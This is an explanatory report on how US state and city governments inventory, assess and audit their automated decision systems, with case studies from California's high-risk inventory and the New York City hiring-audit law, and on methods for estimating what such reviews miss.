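# What state and city reviews of government AI systems catch, and what they miss

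## What reviews do states and cities make of their AI systems, and with what staff?

State, provincial and city governments use software to help their officials make decisions about people. Programs score unemployment claims for signs of fraud, estimate a prisoner's chance of another arrest after release, and flag students whose behavior in an online exam looks like cheating. An automated decision system is software that assists or replaces an official's judgment by scoring, ranking, flagging or recommending. Some governments build their own, but many use procured systems, which they buy or license from a company or use through a contractor. Lawmakers usually single out high-risk systems, those that affect things like benefits, jobs, schooling, health care or liberty, but the definition varies by law.

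States and cities have begun to review their AI systems. By January 2025, at least 30 American states had issued guidance on their agencies' use of AI, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Governments Seek to Leverage AI's Promise While Mitigating Its Hazards* (2025), and some of that guidance called for inventories and impact assessments. An inventory lists the AI systems a government's agencies use. An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, which someone normally answers before the agency starts using the system. An audit is an examination by a body independent of the agency. An oversight board is a panel of volunteers or part-time members who advise on certain technologies or must approve them.

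### One bought tool, four reviews

California's Employment Development Department, which pays the state's unemployment insurance, screens claims with UI Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters product. The software compares a claimant's details with data from outside sources. The data include names, addresses, birth dates, criminal records and the location of mobile devices. The software then produces a risk score and sorts claims into high, medium and low risk. Staff use the result to help decide whether to ask the claimant for more information.

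All of this comes from the employment department's own account in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The technology department compiled the inventory by surveying 182 state agencies. It received answers from 175, excused the other seven, and then met with the agencies that had reported a high-risk system to clarify and confirm their answers. None of the steps it describes involved testing a system.

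The State of California's *California Government Code Section 11546.45.5* (2024) requires the inventory to describe the decision a system supports, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and the measures "in place, if any" against inaccuracy and bias. The employment department filled in every heading. On accuracy, it reported that it works with the vendor to fine-tune the models and tracks match quality, false positives (honest claims that the tool flags as suspect) and how cases end. It gave no figures for any of these, so a reader can't tell how often the tool flags honest claims. On bias, it reported internal reviews and promised a thorough analysis if anyone detected a problem. It also said that people review all of the tool's output and that claimants found ineligible can appeal to an administrative law judge.

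Even so, this entry is fairly full. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from national and transnational registers and found that the registers rarely requested information about appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation. They left out registers run by single cities, so the comparison with a state's list is loose.

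An impact assessment would examine how the tool works in more detail. If a New York agency wanted to use the same product, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* would require it to evaluate whether the tool can achieve its stated objectives, summarize the algorithms and training data behind it, and test it for accuracy, security weaknesses, foreseeable misuse, and discrimination across a long list of protected groups. The agency must repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any material change. Under *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 504*, the agency must send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers at least thirty days before it starts using the tool, and publish it on its website, though it may withhold some sensitive parts. If the assessment finds biased outcomes, the agency must stop using the tool.

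That last duty is strong, but it applies only if the agency reaches an unwelcome finding about its own tool. New York agencies may conduct the assessment themselves or have someone else do it, and the people responsible for human review of the tool's output sign it. For a procured system, the vendor has much of the information the signers need about algorithms and training data. The section expires on July 1, 2028.

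The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, lets the vendor carry out the assessment, which has to cover only the risks of unlawful harm, the system's limitations and how the agency governs its information. The assessment is confidential, so the public cannot get a copy, though the state's technology department can ask for one.

Auditors usually review a tool after it is in use, working from the agency's records as well as its answers to their questions. For UI Fraud Detect, the obvious test would be to sample flagged claims, follow each to its outcome and count how many were honest. A second sample, of claims the tool did not flag, would give some idea of its false negatives, the frauds it missed. The employment department reports that it tracks how cases end, so the data for the first test should exist.

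An oversight board could ask whether the state should use a criminal record or a phone's location at all when it screens people who have lost their jobs, a question that accuracy tests can't settle. Where a government must consult its board before a purchase, members can raise this question early enough to affect the decision. But they usually have to rely on what the agency and the vendor choose to present.

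### Which systems the laws cover

Before a state or city reviews a tool, someone has to decide that the review rules cover it. In California, a system is high-risk if officials use it "to assist or replace" discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. UI Fraud Detect assists such decisions, and the state's employment department reported it.

Texas legislators wrote a narrower test. It covers "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a controlling factor in one. A controlling factor is either the principal basis for the decision or something capable of altering its outcome. The law excludes any system intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to such a decision. A score that only prompts a clerk to ask for documents looks much like a preparatory task, so a Texas agency could reasonably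 conclude that it did not have to do an impact assessment. A claimant's lawyer might reply that a high score can alter the outcome, since someone who never sees the request may lose the benefit. That is a fair argument, but the exclusion applies even to systems that otherwise meet the test.

Whether a tool fits the Texas exclusion can depend on how it is described. The employment department wrote that the system helps to "support the need to request additional information" from claimants. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) listed the same system among those that evaluate whether unemployment claims are fraudulent. Only the department's description fits the exclusion easily.

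New York's law is the broadest of the three states'. It covers software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to "automate, support, or replace" human decision-making, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025). New York State's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* exempts calculators, spreadsheets and tools for internal housekeeping such as ordering office supplies. The law covers a fraud score for benefit claims even if no one has shown that it is high-risk.

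Even within one state, it can be hard to tell which systems count as high-risk. California's statute names six areas of impact: housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Unemployment benefits and taxes are not among them. The employment department supplied its own category, "unemployment insurance," and the technology department accepted it. Yet the technology department's report notes that the six areas do not include tax-related systems. The law's sponsor seems to have had both in mind. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records the sponsor's statement that agencies were using these systems to detect fraud "in unemployment and tax filings." The statute introduces its six areas with the word "including," which ordinarily signals examples rather than a complete list, so an agency could defend reporting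 a tax system. The Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income tax, answered the 2025 survey and reported no high-risk system. The inventory does not show whether it has one that would count under a broader reading.

An agency that is unsure whether its system is high-risk gets limited help. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a few worked examples, such as a system that recommends approving or denying benefits, which is high-risk. It refers agencies that need help interpreting the statute to their own legal counsel. It also warns that the state defines high-risk generative AI differently, so an agency that has already filed the generative AI form must still answer the survey.

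The procured systems on California's list are easier to classify. At least four of the six high-risk systems in use come from companies: the fraud tool, the COMPAS questionnaire that guides prisoners' rehabilitation plans, the exam monitor Proctorio and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays. Systems that combine the state's work with a vendor's are harder to classify. For example, the state's cannabis regulator is developing a tool to check for packaging that might appeal to children. It wrote the instructions itself but relies on an OpenAI model to judge the images.

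### Who reviews, and what they can order

State technology departments do most of the routine review work, and their powers vary widely. California's can survey, question and advise agencies, but under what it calls a federated model, each agency decides for itself whether its systems are high-risk. In the 2025 round, six agencies reported systems as high-risk, then withdrew those reports after rechecking the definition. The technology department agreed with every withdrawal.

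New York's technology office has more power to obtain information. It compiles a statewide inventory, and under *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-F*2* it "may ask and shall receive" information from any state agency. Each agency must separately publish a yearly list of its own tools, according to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated decision-making tools by government agencies* (2026).

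Virginia's review can refuse permission to use an AI system. A 2024 executive order made the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which provides computing to 65 executive agencies, responsible for approving their uses of AI. Uses are exempt only if they are internal, involve no personal data and are still in development. At the end of October 2025, VITA's registry held more than 180 proposed and approved uses, and VITA had approved more than 90, according to *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's research and oversight arm. JLARC also found that some agencies had not entered their uses in the registry and so had skipped the approval process.

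Several kinds of independent office review agencies from outside. State auditors, or in some states elected or appointed comptrollers, examine how agencies spend money and run programs. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct, often within a single department or city. These offices generally have a legal right to records, which most advisory panels lack, but their reports usually end in recommendations that the agency may accept or decline. Legislative research offices such as JLARC report to lawmakers, who can change the law or the budget in response.

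Some review bodies are advisory, such as the panel Texas created in the same act. Its eight members, six from state agencies and two from the public, receive neither pay nor expenses. They share information, consult with the technology department, look for opportunities to use AI and recommend the removal of rules that restrict innovation. Their listed duties don't include examining particular systems. Other Texas officials have the power to stop a purchase. The attorney general can go to court to halt a violation, and an agency can void a contract if the vendor has not fixed a violation after two successive notice periods of about a month each. If a vendor loses more than one contract this way, the state comptroller, who has contracting powers in Texas, may bar it from state work.

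### Staff and money

Most of these arrangements are new, and most of the people who run them are new to the job. The best recent figures come from a survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), the professional body for the heads of state technology departments. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported that 83% had a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses of AI, and 97% had policies or guidance. However, 56% had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges. Only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own, another 16% shared that authority, and just over half could enforce the policy.

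With 33 respondents, 56% comes to about eighteen governments, so a few different answers would move the figure noticeably. The respondents were also describing their own offices, and NASCIO used the results to argue that AI officers should have full authority to set and enforce standards. The 83% measures only whether a route for submitting proposals exists, not how closely anyone looks at them.

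Similarly, Smart Cities Dive reported that only 25% of chief information officers in a NASCIO survey had dedicated funding for AI, though these are different officials from the AI officers. Of the AI officers, 76% were the first to hold the job as their state now defines it. Some are also expected to get agencies to use more AI, which conflicts with their task of reviewing it. Oklahoma's first chief AI and technology officer, who had been chief technology officer of the state's central management agency, spoke on his appointment of a "remarkable opportunity to rethink how government operates," according to Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers* (2025).

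Many state privacy officers play a central role in governing AI, according to NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026). Thirty-one states have a chief privacy officer post, and NASCIO found 28 of them filled. Idaho's chief privacy officer, Taylor Bothke, told a NASCIO meeting in 2026, "I am a team of one, and I have no funding," according to StateTech's *NASCIO 2026 Midyear* (2026). JLARC's briefing on Virginia's AI program lists three staff, who cautioned that they had held too few interviews to know how widespread unreported uses were.

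State audit offices are better off, with full-time professional staff and permanent legal authority, but AI is a small part of their work. The California State Auditor (2025) keeps a list of "high-risk" matters in state government, which are problems serious enough for the auditor to monitor until the state makes significant progress on them. The term is unrelated to the high-risk systems in the technology department's inventory. The December 2025 list includes the Employment Development Department, the housing department, the state's annual financial report and California's process for approving large technology projects. An examination of one fraud score competes with all of these for the auditors' time.

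## How can anyone tell what a review caught and what it missed?

Suppose California's auditors examined UI Fraud Detect and reported that it flags honest claimants who have recently moved house far more often than others. (The fault is invented.) If nobody had already published the problem, the finding is a catch, meaning that the auditors documented a specific fault before the public could learn of it elsewhere. If a newspaper had reported it a year earlier, the finding is a confirmation, which still has some value because an agency can dismiss a news story more easily than an official report. If the auditors examined the tool but never recorded the problem, it is a miss. If no one reviewed the tool, it is a gap.

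Finding a system that nobody outside the agency knew about also counts as a catch, even if the system works perfectly.

One review can miss a fault that another catches. California's technology department listed UI Fraud Detect in its inventory without testing the system. If the invented fault were real, the inventory would have missed it, even though nobody designed the survey to measure false positives. Calling this a miss doesn't blame the compilers, because a legislator who relied on the inventory would be just as uninformed whether they had been careless or had never been asked to look.

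Catches are harder to identify when a scandal prompted the review. Suppose a news story raises fears that a police tool is biased, the city orders an audit, and the auditors find no bias but discover that the tool barely works. The poor performance is a catch rather than a confirmation, because nobody had reported it. Utah's audit of the surveillance company Banjo, which followed press reports about its founder's past, was roughly this kind of case. Because journalists prompted the audit, such a catch may not show that routine reviews work, so a record of catches should note what prompted each review.

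The auditors didn't find the bias people feared, either because it doesn't exist or because their test was too weak to detect it. If it does exist, nobody will know the auditors missed it until someone runs a better test. Any official who reviewed the tool before the city bought it also missed its poor performance, assuming the tool was as bad then.

Critics are often vaguer than this, saying that a tool "may be biased" without naming who is harmed or by how much. If an auditor then measures a particular disparity, that counts as a catch, because the definition requires a specific fault. The more detail the critics gave, though, the closer the finding comes to a confirmation.

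### Five stages between a fault and its repair

A review gets a fault repaired only if someone lists the system, describes it correctly, tests it, finds the fault and then changes something. Failures at each of these stages leave some faults unrepaired.

Some systems never get listed, like the uses of AI missing from Virginia's registry. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, which concerned the office of State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, according to City & State (2026). Other systems get listed under a description that exempts them from review, which could happen to a fraud score that a Texas agency calls a preparatory task.

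A test can be a formality. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them. In some, the auditors had used a random number function to generate fake scores for applicants, so the audit couldn't show how the software treats anyone. Even a sound test may not lead to a finding if no one has decided what result would count as a failure. A finding may not lead to a change, either. City & State reported that by April 2026 New York City had only partly carried out the recommendations on AI that DiNapoli made in 2023.

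The losses compound across the five stages. Suppose each stage passes on 80% of the faults that reach it, which is an invented and fairly generous figure. Agencies would then repair about a third of the faults (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If testing became perfect and the other four stages stayed the same, they would still repair only 41%.

A fault in a system that nobody lists is usually a gap, and a fault that testing fails to find is a miss. A wrong description of a system can cause a gap if it keeps reviewers from looking at the system at all, or a miss if it leads them to examine the wrong thing. A fault that reviewers find still counts as a catch if the agency doesn't fix it, though the people it harms are no better off.

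### The catch rate

The natural way to score reviews is the catch rate, the number of faults they caught divided by all the faults there were to catch:

catch rate = catches ÷ (catches + misses + gaps)

This score covers all of a government's reviews together. The score for a single review leaves out the gaps. Confirmations count on neither side, because a reviewer can't be the first to report a fault that is already public.

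No one knows how many faults a review missed, because some have never been found. An evaluator can count only the ones that came out later, through a lawsuit, a news story or another audit. Those are not a random sample, because someone had to have the motive and the means to expose them. When a fraud tool flags an honest claimant, that person may appeal or call a reporter, but someone whose fraudulent claim gets through has every reason to keep quiet. Faults that visibly hurt many people at once are also more likely to surface than faults that lower a score by a few points.

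The number of problems that reviews catch is uncertain too. If a reviewer's question leads a vendor to fix a tool before launch, usually nobody publishes anything, so the government may be unable to show that the review worked. A confidential impact assessment, like those in Texas, would leave no public record of the fix. Virginia's totals of proposed and approved uses don't show how many of the others the state's technology agency had refused, sent back for changes or not yet reviewed.

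In an invented example, a state's reviewers have published four catches, and reporters have exposed six faults that the reviewers missed. The catch rate appears to be 40%. If there are also thirty faults that nobody has found, the true rate is four in forty, or 10%. If there are no hidden faults, but reviewers got ten more fixed without telling anyone, the true rate is fourteen in twenty, or 70%. The public record is identical in both cases. Undiscovered faults make the apparent rate too high and unpublished fixes make it too low, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

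### A hiring law with no denominator

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows the problem in practice. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year, they must have an independent auditor check how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, its commissioner at the time told the city council (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

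The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

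Most of the employers are private companies, although the law also covers city agencies. It is still a useful comparison for reviews of government AI, because a regulator with little technical staff relies largely on documents to check tools that other organizations bought.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers did not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer has to comply only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice the employer decides whether it does. Two companies could use the same software but have different obligations because they give its scores different weight.

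An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and not published the result. The researchers called this situation null compliance, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law. They could count the employers that complied, but the number that had to comply was "impossible to know."

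Twenty-six employers replied to written inquiries, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the search had missed.

The study also found signs of results that never became public. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. Another company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs in order to comply, an effect of the law that a count of published audits would not show.

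Later evidence looks worse for the tools. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched until November 2024, found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the earlier figure than it seems, because the earlier figure counts individual ratios and each audit contains many of them.

### Checking the same 32 companies twice

One way to get at least a partial count of the problems a review could have found is to have a second team review the same material. The New York State Comptroller's office did this in an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit, published in December 2025, covers July 2023 to June 2025 and remains the best direct measurement of how much such a review misses.

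The city's consumer department checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both accounts agree on the number, but they come from firms that sell services to employers under this law and gain if employers worry about enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, produced 20% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

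If all 17 cases are real breaches, the city caught at most about 6% of all breaches. It found one case, which is one in 17 (5.9%) if that case is among the 17, or one in 18 (5.6%) if it is separate.

The auditors identified only potential violations, and the city declined to investigate them fully, though it said it might look at some. If only four of the 17 turned out to be real, including the one the city found, the city would have caught 25%. Some of the disagreement could come from the rules themselves, which even specialists read differently. A lenient reviewer and a strict one could in good faith reach different verdicts on the same page. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which shouldn't be possible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. The auditors who produced those figures often had a different idea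 of which groups belonged in the comparison.

But the city's reviewers don't seem to have deliberately chosen a lenient reading. DLA Piper reports that they did not use the department's enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The department had an arrangement with that office for this kind of help, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

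The 17 are also instances, not companies. Several may belong to one company, so it would be wrong to say that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, broke the law.

The true total may well be higher. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits they collected. If half of the 32 companies had left it out, that alone would make 16 breaches. The city also took the companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that tracked published bias audits, so the sample could not include employers that ignored the law completely, arguably the worst offenders.

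The count also leaves out discrimination itself, since a company can meet every requirement and still use a biased tool. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Missing data may hide some of this discrimination. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. They calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, though they acknowledged that this was unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

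The consumer department replied to the state auditors that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. It had received very few. But when the auditors called 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints therefore can't show whether nearly everyone obeys the law or complaints are failing to reach the department. The people most affected may not even know that there is something to complain about, since trained students seldom found the notices.

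The department agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and review bias audits more carefully. It declined to research why complaints were so few or to set up a process to look for breaches beyond complaints, so the total number of breaches remains as unclear as before.

The 6% figure describes the department as it was until mid-2025. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection chief. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. Repeating the exercise might produce a better figure.

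### Estimating the total from two lists

Evaluators rarely have a second team to redo a review. What they often have is two incomplete lists of the same thing, and from the overlap between them they can estimate how many items there are in all, including those on neither list:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ items on both

In an invented example, a state's inventory lists 40 AI systems, its purchase records show 25, and 10 appear on both. The estimated total is 40 times 25, divided by 10, or 100.

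We can treat the purchase records as a sample of all the state's systems. Ten of the 25 systems in those records are on the inventory, so the inventory seems to include 40% of the state's systems. If its 40 entries are 40% of the total, the total is 100. The two lists together include 55 different systems (40 plus 25, minus the 10 on both), so about 45 systems are on neither list and are potential gaps.

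The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other. This is doubtful in government. A large, expensive, controversial system will probably appear in the purchase records, and the official who fills in the inventory will probably remember it. A cheap add-on to an office program may be missing from both lists.

This can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the invented state really has 100 systems, 20 conspicuous and 80 obscure. Both lists include all 20 conspicuous systems. The inventory also includes 20 obscure ones and the purchase records include 5, with one in common. The lists still contain 40 and 25 systems, but now 21 are on both. The formula gives 40 times 25, divided by 21, or about 48. The lists contain 44 different systems between them, so the evaluator would conclude that only about four are missing, when 56 are.

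Making separate estimates for conspicuous and obscure systems would help, if someone could sort them reliably. But the estimate for the obscure group would depend on the single system that appears on both lists. With 20 obscure systems on one list and 5 on the other, the estimate is 20 times 5, divided by 1, or 100, when the real number is 80. If the lists had shared two obscure systems, the estimate would have been 50, and if they had shared none, there would have been no estimate.

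The estimate can also come out too high if officials leave a tool off the inventory because they assume the contract is a sufficient record, which shrinks the overlap between the lists. The same happens when one list gives a product's name and the other gives only the vendor's, so an evaluator counts one system as two. For example, California's inventory lists UI Fraud Detect, while a purchase record might say only Thomson Reuters.

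Something like the conspicuous-systems problem arose with the New York hiring audits. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, 14 from employers and 5 from software vendors. Their collection was "largely identical" to one that civil society researchers assembled separately. But neither list could include the audits that employers paid for and never posted, so the close match doesn't show that almost nothing was left to find. Gerchick and colleagues later identified 25 reports for 2023, and 44 in all by November 2024. This increase is weaker evidence that the first lists were incomplete, because employers may have published some of these reports after the early searches.

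An evaluator who can choose the second list can avoid this problem, because the method needs only one of the two lists to be unbiased. Inspectors could pick staff offices at random and record all the software in use there. If they found 25 of the invented state's 100 systems this way, about ten would be on the inventory whether or not it overrepresented conspicuous systems, and the estimate would be close to 100.

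## Do inventories find the systems in use?

Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, requires California's technology department to inventory every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, and to report the results to the legislature every year until 2029. California asked its agencies what systems they had instead of sending inspectors to each office. This costs much less, but it leaves each agency to decide what counts.

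### The first count was zero

The California Department of Technology listed 204 agencies and emailed their technology chiefs instructions and the legal definition of a high-risk system. It sent weekly reminders until the deadline at the end of August 2024. In all, 198 agencies answered, and none reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

The prisons department and the Employment Development Department were among those that answered. CalMatters, a news organization that covers California government, pointed out that both had well-known systems that seemed to fit the definition. The prisons department gives most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending. The employment department scored claims with Thomson Reuters software in 2020 and then paused payments to 1.1 million people, about 600,000 of whom had legitimate claims. It refused to tell CalMatters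 whether it still used the software.

The employment department had a possible excuse, since unemployment benefits are not among the six areas the statute names. The prisons department is harder to excuse. Criminal justice is on the list, and state regulations require the department to use its risk scores, so officials can hardly have forgotten them. The statute covers systems that assist decisions as well as those that replace them, though officials may have reasoned that the scores did not count because they only guide the staff who make the decision.

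When CalMatters asked whether the two systems qualified, Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said it was up to agencies to interpret the law. He said of their use of such tools, "we rely on those departments to accurately report that information up."

The count of zero was also hard to reconcile with three cost estimates by legislative staff. The estimates were for a bill that would have made agencies assess the algorithms behind "consequential" decisions, and they put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat suggested that agencies might have been planning future systems, but said he couldn't fully explain the discrepancy.

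Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, listed seven examples of automation that California agencies had publicly disclosed. Software that reads documents to gauge whether someone qualifies for affordable health insurance probably makes or assists a decision with legal effect, but a chatbot that talks to students about financial aid does not obviously do so. She blamed the inventory's omissions on an ad hoc survey that consisted of two emails. The technology department described more contact than that, and 97% of agencies answered. More reminders could not have fixed the problem, because the agencies with the best-known systems had already replied that they had none.

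### The second count found eight

For the next report, published in 2026, the department surveyed 182 agencies, down from 204, mostly because it counted the California State University once instead of as 24 separate bodies. The list included systems from four agencies, and six of those systems were in use.

The prisons department has three:

- COMPAS, a 74-question interview, guides rehabilitation plans.
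- The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release.
- The Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System recommends how severely to respond to a parole violation, and whether to keep a person on parole or discharge them.

California State University reported the exam monitor Proctorio and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays. The employment department reported UI Fraud Detect. The cannabis regulator's packaging checker was still in development. The eighth system was a customized GPT for finding job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. One California State University campus tried it in 2025 and dropped it that October.

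Few of these were new discoveries. Journalists had already written about the prison scores and the fraud software, and KPBS noted that the prisons department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The most likely exception is the GPT trial, since outsiders had little chance of hearing about an experiment on one campus. The legislature learned of it after the university had ended it.

### A check that could only shorten the list

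The California Department of Technology said the list was longer because it had evaluated the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies to question them, KPBS reported. The department's report describes the procedure.

1. It checked whether the forms were complete, but only those on which an agency had marked a system as high-risk.
2. It prepared follow-up questions on four points: whether the automated features were switched on, whether the system had a legal or similarly significant effect on people, what area of life it affected, and whether staff acted immediately on a simple output or weighed a more complex one in a longer review.
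3. It met with those agencies to go over their answers.
4. It showed agencies that had changed their minds how to amend their forms.
5. It added the systems that agencies confirmed.

Each of these steps starts with a system that an agency has already reported. The meetings could remove a system from the list but could not find one that an agency had left out. A missing system could be added only if the agency filed a supplemental form after the deadline.

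So the meetings don't explain why the prisons and employment departments changed their answers. Better instructions may have helped, and the previous year's embarrassing press coverage may have too. But such coverage can only prompt an agency to change its answer about a system that reporters already know about.

Ten agencies reported a high-risk system at some stage, and six of them withdrew everything they had reported. The other 165 that answered said they had none, and the department described no check on them. Interviewing officials at 30 of those 165 agencies, chosen at random, would have been a useful test. If 15 of the 165 had an unreported system, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 15. The interviewers would still have to recognize a high-risk system when an official described one.

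The six agencies withdrew seven systems, because the transportation department, Caltrans, had reported two:

| Agency | System withdrawn | Main reason the agency gave |
|---|---|---|
| Caltrans | Traffic Mobility Insights | Informs broad research, not decisions about individuals |
| Caltrans | Vulnerable Roadside Users | Informs broad research, not decisions about individuals |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine | SentinelOne Managed Detection and Response | A cybersecurity tool with no material effect on individuals |
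| California Science Center | ACC7 Avigilon Control Center | Automated decision features are switched off |
| Department of Finance | Legislative Bill Analysis | No material effect on individuals |
| Department of Rehabilitation | Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | Only compiles data, which the law excludes |
| Health Care Access and Information | Funding Portal | Uses no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility |

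Most of these withdrawals look right. A cybersecurity monitor, for example, does not belong on a list of systems that make decisions about people. Two are harder to judge. One is the system used by the Department of Rehabilitation, which helps people with disabilities find work. The system's name mentions modeling, but the technology department published no description of the withdrawn systems, so readers have only the agency's reason for the withdrawal. The other is the Funding Portal, which shows a limit of the law's definition. The law covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, so it may not cover a program that applies fixed rules, even though such a program can also turn away people who qualify.

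The agencies did not all apply the same test. Caltrans argued that Traffic Mobility Insights does not "substantially assist" human decisions, but the statute says only "assist." This probably made no difference for a traffic research tool, but an agency with a risk score could use the word "substantially" to keep it off the list. The technology department's question about simple and complex outputs creates a similar loophole, because a score that staff weigh in a longer review still assists them. The employment department reported UI Fraud Detect even though it described the tool as one of many factors, but another agency might not report a similar tool.

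### Who did not have to answer

The law excludes the University of California, the legislature, the courts and most boards. CalMatters noted that it also leaves out local governments and school districts. So California State University's exam monitor is on the list, but the same product at a University of California campus would not be. Prison staff have to report a risk score, but a court would not have to report the same score if a judge consulted it.

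The technology department excused seven agencies from the second survey. Four were covered by another agency's answer, one was no longer active, and one was not a state agency. The seventh, the State Compensation Insurance Fund, said a statute exempted it. The fund sells workers' compensation insurance, so it makes decisions about injured people's claims, and the inventory can't show whether software helps it make them. The Student Aid Commission, whose chatbot Siegel Singh listed, was not among the agencies that had to answer.

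Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, answered both surveys but has no system on either list. CalMatters reported that the marketplace did not have to report to the technology department, but the department lists it among the agencies that did. Siegel Singh named it as the agency that uses automated document processing to assess eligibility for insurance, and health care is one of the six areas in the statute. This looks like the clearest remaining omission, unless the agency believes that reading the documents is not part of the decision.

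Generative AI pilots are mostly missing too. KPBS cited Poppy, an assistant for state employees, and the university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT. Many uses of a general assistant would fall outside the definition of high-risk, so their absence may be correct. The state compiles a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

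### What a reader learns from an entry

The eight entries in the 2026 inventory follow the headings the law requires, from a system's purpose to its safeguards, and none includes an error rate.

The prisons department wrote that it periodically commissions independent validation studies of COMPAS, but did not report their findings. It cited a RAND Corporation report on risk and needs assessments in prisons, and acknowledged that the report does not directly compare particular tools. For the CSRA, it cited work by the University of California, Irvine, which developed the score and later checked it again. It also cited a critical report by the state auditor on the department's rehabilitation programs, without describing the findings. A legislator who wanted to know how often either score is wrong would have to look up the studies.

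The university's entries for Proctorio and Turnitin contain less information. Neither lists safeguards for accuracy or bias, although the law asks for such measures "if any." The research in the Proctorio entry covers cost, internet speed and students' attitudes to online proctoring. For Turnitin, the university recorded that outside studies had found false positives, especially with non-native English writers and simple, formulaic essays, but it gave no rate. The entry confirms a problem that others had already published.

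The cannabis regulator came closest to reporting a test result. It had compared its image checker with human inspectors on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results." A reader can't tell how often the tool and the inspectors disagreed, or which was right when they did.

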